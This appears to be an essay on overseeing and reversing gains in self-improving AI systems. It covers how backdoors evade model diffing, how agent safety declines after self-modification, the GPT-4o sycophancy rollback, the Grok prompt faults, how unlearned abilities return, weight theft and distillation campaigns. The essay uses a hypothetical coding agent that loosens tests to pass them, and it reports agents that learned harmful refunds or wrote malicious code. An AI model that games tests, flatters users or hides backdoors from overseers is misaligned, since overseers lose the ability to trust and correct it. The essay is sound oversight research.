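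However, Petrowitsch and colleagues could make every method fail with at least one of two kinds of evasion. Comparisons of outputs and activations on ordinary text work only if the backdoor leaves some trace there, and training can suppress that trace. Other changes to the network or its training can hide a backdoor from comparisons of weights. A gain might also escape detection without anyone trying to hide it, because developers sometimes penalise changes in a model's ordinary behaviour to limit side effects.

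One weight-based method also raised false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method ranked the trigger as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. It had found a word that the models became sensitive to in training, which is not necessarily a sign of a backdoor. A system that improves itself every day would produce many such words, and an overseer would have to investigate them.

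### How much can interpretability explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious than model diffing. It aims to explain how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. With a complete explanation, an overseer could work out how a gain would affect the model's behaviour in untested situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

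Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team, describes a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, so the Anthropic team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

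Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It already bases some of its monitors on them, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor might reveal that the coding agent is about to loosen a test even if the agent's written reasoning doesn't mention it. These monitors are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

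These tools help explain what a model is doing on a particular task. They help less with predicting the effects of a gain, because a monitor can translate only activity that has occurred. If the agent loosens tests only in projects with a deadline, the monitor can't detect this until the agent works on one.

### Are readable gains safer?

If being able to read a gain protects people, systems that store gains in text and code should stay safer than those that store them in weights. In the most direct test of this, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents that improved themselves by training the model, saving memories, making or adopting tools, or revising the workflow (the sequence of steps in which the scaffold calls the model).

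| What the agent changed | Location | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests (one 7-billion-weight model) | Above 62.8% | 59.5% |
| Memory | Prompts | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | Scaffold | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools it made | Scaffold | Unsafe results in risky tasks (average of eight models) | Not measured | 65.5% |
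| Tools from the internet | External artifacts | Refusals to adopt code with hidden malicious parts (six models) | Not measured | 0.3% to 7.3% |

Safety problems appeared in every location. The figures don't show which location is most dangerous, because the experiments used different models and tests. They also don't support the idea that a gain is safe because people can read it.

Shao and colleagues found that every model trained on material it had generated became less safe, and that the decline was gradual in the runs they followed over time. This happened even when the training material contained nothing openly harmful, so reading it would not have given an overseer much warning. Another agent, which operated a computer, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites after it trained itself.

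The memory result comes from a coding agent that worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code. Shao and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no saved strategies, so simply having more text about coding in the prompt, regardless of the advice in it, may have contributed to the drop in refusals.

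In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds before its safety collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

The revised workflow looks harmless. It makes three separate attempts at a programming task, and a model then picks the best one. Some rough arithmetic shows how this could reduce refusals. The original workflow refused 36.3% of malicious requests. If the three attempts were independent, and the model always preferred code to a refusal, the new workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

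0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step could favour more complete malicious code over a harmless simulation.

A reviewer could have predicted this effect from the code, but only by asking what the workflow would do with a harmful request. Because the workflow was meant to write better programs, a reviewer would naturally check whether it did. In both the refund and workflow cases, readable records helped researchers find the cause, but only after safety had fallen. For the self-trained models, Shao and colleagues could offer only general hypotheses about the cause.

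Knowing the cause didn't make the problem easy to fix. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the selecting step raised the workflow's refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised the self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its starting level. The researchers recommend testing every changed component for safety before the agent uses it, which makes sense for new memories as much as for new checkpoints.

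### Newer models and more careful readers

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool experiments with 11 newer models, but not the model-training or workflow experiments. They work at the same laboratory as many of the original researchers, and some people worked on both studies, so this was not an independent replication.

The memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and ratings that made a harmful shortcut look successful. With these memories, 10 of the 11 models responded unsafely in 62.5% to 80% of cases. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did.

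The overall figures exaggerate the effect of memory, because the same ten models responded unsafely in 40% to 80% of the sales cases even without it. The evidence is clearer in customer service, where memories raised the share of unsafe responses from at most 10% to at least 90% for all ten models. Researchers wrote the memories in the original version of this experiment, so the cases show how models react to misleading experience, but not how often agents would collect it in ordinary use.

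Liu and colleagues also let agents revise their own instructions and memories for 48 hours while using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. More reassuringly, this did not appear to make the agents less safe, though two days is a short time.

The experiment with tools from the internet comes closest to testing whether reading a change is enough to catch a problem. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, gave the agents the projects as text, and asked them to turn the projects into tools. The text included the malicious code, but the agents rarely objected. When the researchers told them to assess the project's safety first, one model's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69%.

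The newer models varied more. Without a safety reminder, they accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. With a reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro accepted only about 3%, while Seed-OSS-36B accepted 89%. The code was equally readable in both cases, so a reviewer who asks only whether a change improves the agent's score may overlook a danger that is visible in the text. A human reviewer might do better or worse than these models, but none of these experiments had a person review the agents' changes before they took effect.

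## Can a gain be undone?

Suppose an overseer discovers that the coding agent has learned to loosen tests, and asks the developer to undo this. The developer could restore the version of the agent from before the change, or try to remove only this habit and keep everything else the agent has learned since. The overseer may also want an assurance that the habit will not return. Restoring the earlier version is easy wherever the gain is stored, if the right files exist. Removing a single gain is much easier in text than in weights, and preventing its return is hard everywhere.

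### Restoring an earlier version

Checkpoints, skill files and programs are all files, so a developer who has kept the old version can restore it. That won't undo the gain if copies of the new version are running where the developer can't reach them. The developer may also need to keep several old versions. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated behaved safely for dozens of rounds before it collapsed, so the version just before the collapse might already have contained the bad lesson.

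Two companies had to make repairs of this kind in 2025. In both cases employees made the changes, so neither was self-improvement, but a developer would repair a self-improving system in much the same way.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

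OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The automatic test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

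OpenAI therefore took longer to recognise the problem than to repair it. It restored the old model before it had worked out the cause, and even later it gave only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. An overseer can restore an old version without understanding the new one, but the developer then also loses whatever was good about the update.

### Finding the faulty instruction

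xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly had to correct Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May that had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to monitor Grok around the clock.

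The fault in July was in the code surrounding the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated a program that handles posts before they reach Grok, and the update added discarded instructions to the prompt. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning and disabled Grok's replies on X after the update had been live for 16 hours.

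To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes. The results pointed to three instructions: to speak plainly without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The second and third led Grok to join in when it replied to a hateful post, though they look harmless. xAI then removed the faulty code and restructured the system.

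OpenAI had no such quick test for its finished model, because taking out the thumbs-up reward means repeating the training without it.

The diagnosis comes from xAI, and outsiders could do little to check it. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the sentence about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. This fits the company's explanation that separate code added the sentence, but it also means that nobody could have found it by reading the public prompts. PolitiFact reported that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, days before the incident, so those changes may have contributed.

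### Removing one gain and keeping the rest

If the rule about loosening tests is a line in a skill file, the developer can delete the line. The diff shows exactly what was removed, and the rest of the file is unchanged. A developer can usually remove a tool from the scaffold in the same way.

When the habit is in the weights, the most thorough method is to go back to a checkpoint from before the lesson and repeat all the later training without it, which may cost far more than the gain is worth. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to get a similar result with less computation by training the existing model a little further. The developer prepares *forget data*, representing what the model should lose, and *retain data*, representing what it should keep.

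One common method that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists is gradient ascent. Where ordinary training subtracts the gradient, this method adds the gradient for the forget data, so the model gets worse at it. With a term to protect other abilities, one step is:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η∇L(θₖ; F) − ηλ∇L(θₖ; R)

F is a batch of forget data, R is a batch of retain data, and λ sets how strongly the step protects what the model should keep. For the coding agent, F might contain sessions in which it loosened a test, and R might contain sessions in which it repaired the fault.

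Gradient ascent makes a model unlearn by raising its loss on the forget data. That loss has no upper limit, so too many steps can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation is gentler because it makes smaller updates once the model is unlikely to produce the unwanted answers. Representation misdirection changes the model's internal activations so that its answers on a forbidden subject are close to random.

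All these methods change what the model does when someone tests it. The model may still have the ability but no longer use it.

### Do removed abilities come back?

Researchers can test whether an ability is gone by briefly retraining the model. If it is gone, the model should have to learn it again from the beginning. If the ability returns after a few training steps, most of it was probably still there.

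*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports such an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model originally answered 64.8% of questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Gradient ascent reduced this to 38.9%. The researchers then trained an adapter on 100 questions from the same field, and within 25 steps the score was back to 61.0%. The share of the lost accuracy that returned was:

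(61.0 − 38.9) / (64.8 − 38.9) ≈ 0.85

A hundred questions are unlikely to teach a model the answers to all the others, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. A more robust method held the score down to 58.4% after 100 steps of retraining, compared with 64.5% for gradient ascent. The paper calls the lower score "substantially suppressed", although the difference is only about six points.

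Unlearning also seems shallow when developers use it to remove a behaviour, which is closer to the case of the loosened tests. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes removing deceptive behaviour from open-weight models and then restoring it by ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) tests unlearned models without retraining them. The researchers ran the original model, copied its internal signals at one layer into the unlearned model, and let the unlearned model finish the calculation. After unlearning by representation misdirection, copying at layer 6 restored the original accuracy on 100 biology questions. Two of the layers that unlearning had changed came later in the calculation, so their changes did not block the knowledge. Another method, ELM, was more resistant, and the researchers had to bypass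 almost all of its edited layers before accuracy recovered.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the retraining experiments because the copied signals may themselves contain the knowledge. The paper acknowledges that recovery in this test doesn't prove the unlearned model had kept any of that knowledge.

Researchers usually treat retraining as something an attacker does, but a self-improving system may retrain itself routinely. Cursor, for example, can release a newly trained version of Composer about every five hours. If a developer used unlearning to remove such a model's habit of loosening tests but left the scoring program unchanged, training would reward the model whenever it happened to loosen a test again. The retraining experiments suggest that the habit could then return quickly. Even harmless training material might help revive it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies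 syntax as a hidden cause of unlearning failures, which would mean that the form of the training sentences matters as well as their subject.

### When later changes depend on the deleted one

Deleting text is simple, but other text may depend on it. Suppose the coding agent built a tool that reruns failed tests in isolation, and later wrote a skill file with an instruction to ignore any failure the tool does not reproduce. A developer then deletes the tool because it is slow. If the agent stops with an error when it can't find the tool, someone will notice. But if it treats the tool's missing report as a report of no failures, it will start to ignore real bugs.

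A version-control program can reverse an old change automatically, but it warns of a conflict only when later edits touched the same or neighbouring lines. Here the tool and the skill file are separate, so the program would give no warning. Dependency lists like Meta's would help if someone had recorded the connection. No such list exists for weights. Every later training step started from weights that already contained the unwanted gain, so the developer has to test the whole model again after unlearning.

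Restoring a complete earlier version avoids broken dependencies, because its parts once worked together, but the developer loses every later gain, including fixes for other faults.

Neither method undoes what the agent did in the meantime. The tests it loosened in users' projects stay loose until someone repairs them, and records of those sessions may already be in the training data for the next model.

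### A lesson that the system can learn again

Deleting a lesson leaves in place the records that led to it. Lin and colleagues found that, on one task, a small model wrote much the same skill file as Claude Opus 4.6. If that is typical, deleting the file achieves little, because the next evolver to read similar records will probably write it again. As long as the scoring program rewards every passing test, each new record will show that loosening tests works.

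This argument is strongest for lessons that are obvious from a record of failures. Other gains, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, take more searching to find, and a second run might take a different path and end with a different agent. Deleting such a gain, along with all its copies and records, could set a developer back considerably.

Unwanted behaviour can also return through material outside the system. A few days after the July incident, xAI said that its new model, Grok 4, had searched the web when users asked for its surname and had found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The company had deleted the instructions that caused the original outburst, but reports of it were still online. In the statement, which Willison quotes, xAI says it adjusted the prompts again. Willison also found an instruction in Grok 4's prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI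 had apparently removed from Grok 3's prompt because of the incident.

To stop a gain from returning, a developer has to change the conditions that produced it. For the coding agent, the scoring program would need to check whether a repaired test still catches the bug. The developer can also keep a record of the deleted rule for the evolver to read, much as SkillOpt keeps a list of rejected edits, and test each new version for the old behaviour. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. These measures can fail if the behaviour returns in a form that nobody thought to test.

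### Could people forget how to build an atomic bomb?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the usual view of dangerous inventions. They accept that textbook physics will survive, but building a bomb also requires tacit knowledge, which is lost if no new generation learns it from the people who have it. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, people would have to reinvent much of the weapon.

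*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints their full study, which starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 its physicists had the basic idea of the bomb and most of the necessary nuclear physics. The first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off almost simultaneously.

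The second body of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up.

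MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long different countries took:

| Country | Start of programme and first test | What the designers had to work from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Published and wartime physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
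| France | 1955–1960 | Apparently no earlier design |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Some Soviet data on implosion, but little help from Soviet weapons designers |

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the original project, when they should have been faster if a description were enough. Soviet engineers had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and the British ended up with a different design. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, yet its first two test bombs failed. However, it had deliberately tried a new design, so this was not a failed attempt at copying.

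### Objections to the case

The dates in the table are weak evidence on their own. They also depend on how long each country took to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and countries differed in money and urgency. Many of the designers also had a reason to stress experience, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems, but point out that designers who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

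Another objection is that a few capable people can work out a design on their own. Nautilus describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a credible one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but didn't have to build it, and building was the part that had taken thousands of people at Los Alamos. The experiment is better evidence that the idea would survive than that the skill to build it would.

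Modern equipment might replace the skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories can buy a machine. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite Iraq, which bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from abroad but had no finished design by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

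They also concede that a later programme would know that a bomb is possible, could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power, and might settle for a crude weapon. They therefore claim only that the programme would be delayed, an effect they compare to friction. The delay could still be valuable because it would give others more time to detect the programme.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A determined state could probably rebuild its weapons eventually, so disarmament has to reduce its ability and desire to do so. This involves dismantling the factories, institutions and shared beliefs that support the weapons, as well as letting skills fade. An essay in Common Dreams rejects the emphasis on forgetting, because people abandon plenty of technologies they still know how to make.

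### What copied weights change

MacKenzie defines tacit knowledge partly as knowledge that people cannot effectively store or transfer by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. The case for uninvention depends on this condition, and a checkpoint does not meet it because it is a computer file. People can copy it without training apprentices, and its skills don't fade even if nobody uses it for forty years.

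Waiting for the knowledge to die out will not undo a gain stored in weights as long as one usable copy exists. Running that copy requires suitable chips and software, so an overseer may be able to restrict its use by controlling access to them, much as governments try to control plutonium and enriched uranium. However, these controls would not remove the skill from the weights.

If an overseer finds and deletes every copy, the developer has to train the gain again. Retraining brings back something like MacKenzie and Spinardi's friction, because the new model may not acquire quite the same skill. The amount of friction depends on what else survives. A developer who still has the training code, the data and people who know how to run them may need only computing power and time.

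The argument about forgetting still applies to the people who work with AI systems. The United States stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and weapons designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. One designer recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. Similarly, a software team that has relied on a coding agent for years could switch it off in a minute, then find that nobody remembers how to repair a flaky test.

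## How do gains spread to other systems and organisations?

A developer usually can't recall a gain once another organisation has a copy. Suppose one developer's coding agent learns to isolate flaky tests, and a competitor's agent later starts doing the same. The competitor may have stolen the original agent's weights, copied its skill file, read a paper about the method, hired one of the engineers, or trained a model on the agent's answers. These routes differ in cost and in how much of the gain they transfer.

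### Ways out of a company

A developer may publish a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, or someone may leak or steal them. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them for public download.

A thief doesn't have to understand a checkpoint but does have to move it. The time this takes is:

t = N × b / r

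Copying a model's weights takes Nb/r seconds, where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits used to store each one, and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 19 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy takes 13 days, which gives the company time to notice.

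Such a limit does not protect text. SkillOpt's longest skill file had 1,995 tokens, or roughly eight kilobytes, which would pass through the slower connection in less than a tenth of a second. An employee could also photograph it. A scaffold is larger, but a coding agent's scaffold often runs on the customer's computer, where the customer can study it.

A method can spread through a published paper or through an engineer who changes employers. The engineer can describe in an afternoon a method that took thousands of experiments to find, and can warn the new employer about the ideas that failed. Argote and Ingram would expect the new employer to get only part of the benefit, since the method may rely on data, software and colleagues at the old employer.

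### Moving skill files and scaffolds to another model

A copied file is useful only if it works with the recipient's model. Several experiments in 2026 tested this, with results ranging from a 44-point gain to a seven-point loss.

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a package of skill files for each of 85 tasks in SkillsBench. A second session of the same model, which saw the results but not the files, wrote tests and explained any failures. Whenever a package passed those tests, the benchmark's hidden tests returned only a pass or fail, up to five times per task. Opus solved 30.6% of the tasks without skill files, 53.5% with human-written files, and 71.1% with its own.

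Zhang and colleagues then gave Opus's files to six other models. Their scores rose by 35.4 points for GPT-5.2 to 44.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six, went from 4.9% to 43.1%, so every model did better with the files than Opus did without them.

However, the six models attempted the same 85 tasks for which Opus had written the files. Opus had written them while its own attempts at those tasks were being marked right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows that other models can use the files, but not that the lessons help with new work.

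In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved a whole scaffold together with its prompts. A GPT-5.4 agent started with a single command-line tool. An evolver then edited the agent's instructions, tools, memory and other files for ten rounds, using the 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. The agent's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

Without further changes, the finished scaffold raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus's by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 5.1. The paper reports gains on five alternative models, but two of these are GPT-5.4 itself, set to reason less or more than before. Each of those two gained only 2.3 points, about two tasks. The evolver had fitted the scaffold's time limits to the original setting, so when GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer, more of its attempts ran out of time.

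These tests again used the tasks on which the scaffold had been evolved. On 500 different software problems, the same scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two problems, and used 12% fewer tokens. The benefit on these new problems was mostly lower token use, although the paper presents its results as evidence of general engineering experience.

In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to three models but withheld 55 test tasks from the evolver. Each model gained between 3.6 and 9.1 points from the scaffold evolved with it. Exchanging scaffolds gave mixed results. GLM gained 7.3 points with DeepSeek's scaffold and lost 7.3 with GPT-5.4's, while GPT-5.4 lost 3.6 points with DeepSeek's. Whether any single exchange helped or hurt is uncertain, because 7.3 points is only four of the 55 tasks and the unimproved agent's score varied by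 up to two tasks between runs. On tasks from other fields, most exchanges either left the score unchanged or lowered it.

Two other experiments found small gains on new tasks. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) had agents rewrite their own programs using only records of earlier rewrites, without any benchmark tasks. They then swapped the finished agents between GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 models. In all four swaps, the models solved two to five more tasks out of 120. In *Evo-Harness*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 evolve skills on one set of software problems, then gave those skills to Claude Opus 4.7 for another set. Opus's score on that second set rose from 68.8% to 73.4%.

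| Source | What moved | Test tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CoEvoSkills) | Skill files, to six other models | Same as during evolution | +35.4 to +44.1 |
| Lin and colleagues (Agentic Harness Engineering) | Scaffold and prompts, to three other models | Same as during evolution | +5.1 to +10.1 |
| Lin and colleagues (Agentic Harness Engineering) | Scaffold and prompts, with the original model | New | +0.4 |
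| Wei and colleagues (Evo-Harness) | Skill files, from Sonnet to Opus | New | +4.6 |
| Yang and colleagues (SelfSearch) | Scaffold and prompts, between two model families | New | +1.6 to +4.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues (SEAGym) | Scaffold and prompts, among three models | New | Results include +7.3, −3.6 and −7.3 |

### Why the results differ so much

Task overlap probably explains most of the difference. The big gains all come from tests that repeated the tasks used during evolution, and files more specific to those tasks helped more. CoEvoSkills produced a separate package for every task, while Agentic Harness Engineering produced one scaffold for all 89. Starting scores matter too, since a model that solves 5% of the tasks has far more room to improve than one that solves 70%.

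A scaffold edit usually fixes a mistake that some model kept making, so it helps another model only if that model makes the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek's runs led to edits that improved result checking and recovery from tool errors, while GPT-5.4's runs led to rules about output files and about how much checking is enough. A rule to rerun a failing test by itself helps an agent that starts editing too soon, but it only adds text to read for an agent that already reruns tests.

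The recipient must also be able to use the advice. Wei and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 solved 70.7% of software problems without skills, 75.3% with skills it evolved itself and 76.0% with skills that Sonnet 4.5 evolved. Sonnet solved 58.0% without skills, but only 55.3% with its own and 55.7% with Opus's. Sonnet's skills therefore helped a stronger model but not Sonnet itself. This fits Szulanski's finding that a recipient's lack of absorptive capacity is the largest barrier to transfer within companies. Weak models gained as much as strong ones in CoEvoSkills, but its skills were detailed guides to particular tasks, with scripts, which are easier to use than general advice.

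Finally, the agent has to find the right advice for the task. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extracted procedures from the work of three models and gave them to three others. The procedures helped in all 24 combinations of model, scaffold and field, and the average gain for each model was between 5.8 and 10.5 points. But the study used its own labels to pick the procedures for each test task, which a working agent wouldn't have. It also tested three automatic methods, in which each agent learned from its own earlier work. Each method lowered the score in at least one setting. In the worst result, an agent retrieved the most similar-looking past case for each problem, and its success rate on software problems fell from 45.8% to 9.5%. Advice from one model family can evidently help another, but agents can't yet reliably choose when to apply it.

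A recipient can also copy a bad version. In one SEAGym run, the agent solved 34 of 80 training tasks at the start, six after the fourth of five rounds, and 43 at the end. The drop happened because an edit broke the way the scaffold built its messages. Another company that copied the scaffold at that point would have received an agent much worse than the one the run started with.

### Do links travel worst?

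Argote and Ingram argued that knowledge held in the links among people, tools and tasks is the hardest to transfer, especially where people are involved. If the model takes the person's place in an AI system, swapping the model should lose more of the gains than changing the tools or tasks.

*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) provides a rough test of whether gains transfer between models. Zhao, Xu and colleagues moved complete sets of skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, keeping the same six benchmarks. The receiving model improved in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.2 points on average. Skills that a model had evolved for itself still worked better on average.

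They also kept the model and changed the kind of task, moving one part of the skill set at a time from two benchmarks to the others. Averaging their ten results for each part gives:

| Part of the skill set | Average change in points | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| General control, such as when to plan, check and stop | +3.6 | 9 of 10 |
| Advice for particular situations | 0.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Notes on using particular tools | −0.5 | 1 of 10 |
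| Scripts | −0.7 | 1 of 10 |

In this study, knowledge transferred better between workers than between tasks, the reverse of what a simple reading of Argote and Ingram would suggest. One likely reason is that language models differ less than people do, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Another is that Argote and Ingram expected links between tools and tasks to transfer well because machines and standard procedures vary little from place to place. When the task changes completely, a note about a spreadsheet program no longer applies. The agents loaded the tool notes in at most 1% of cases and the scripts in at most 3%, so the small losses in the table may be mostly noise.

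The SEAGym results are closer to the original claim, because a scaffold that fitted one model sometimes hurt another. But a company can avoid this problem more easily with AI than with people. Two companies can rent the same model at once, whereas the bakery chain couldn't put the same baker and colleague in two shops. A company that copies another's scaffold can therefore run it on the model it was fitted to.

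### Distillation: copying a skill from its results

A competitor without access to the files or the weights can still copy some of a model's capability through distillation. The competitor sends the model many tasks, records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Some of what the original model's weights contain ends up in the new model's weights, so a gain can spread even if nobody can read it or write it down.

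The competitor needs many answers because each one reveals little. Suppose the teacher isolates a suspicious test 80% of the time. Its owner can read this probability directly from the model's calculations, but an outsider usually sees only what the model did on each attempt. After n attempts, the typical error in the outsider's estimate of a probability p is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model makes a particular choice 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 attempts still has a standard error of four percentage points, and it covers only one decision in one situation. A student model learns from all the words in an answer, so it doesn't need 100 attempts for every choice, but it does need answers to a wide range of tasks.

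A competitor that distils a model copies only what it asks the model about, whereas a stolen checkpoint contains every skill of the original. The competitor also chooses which answers to keep, and a student model trained only on useful answers may not learn to refuse harmful requests as the original does.

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), these Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory also lists the American models that each company targeted, as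 Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

According to the agencies, the companies avoid detection by spreading their requests over many cloud providers and resellers, some of which hide who sent them. They use proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also try to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, and check the quality of the answers in case the provider has tampered with them.

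A company that sells its model's answers is also selling potential training material for other models. Distillation campaigns that collect these answers are hard to stop because a request to repair a flaky test looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or a distiller. Only the volume and pattern of requests distinguish the distiller, so spreading the requests out makes a campaign harder to detect.

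### How much does distillation explain?

The advisory acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but criticises the scale, the evasion and the breaches of the American companies' terms of use. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

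The two sides also disagree about how important distillation is. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

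The quantity of distilled data alone doesn't show how much it contributes to a model's capability. DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, far too little to supply the model's general knowledge. But small amounts of data can have large effects late in training, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found when flawed medical answers made up 1% of their training data. Good reasoning examples might have an equally large effect.

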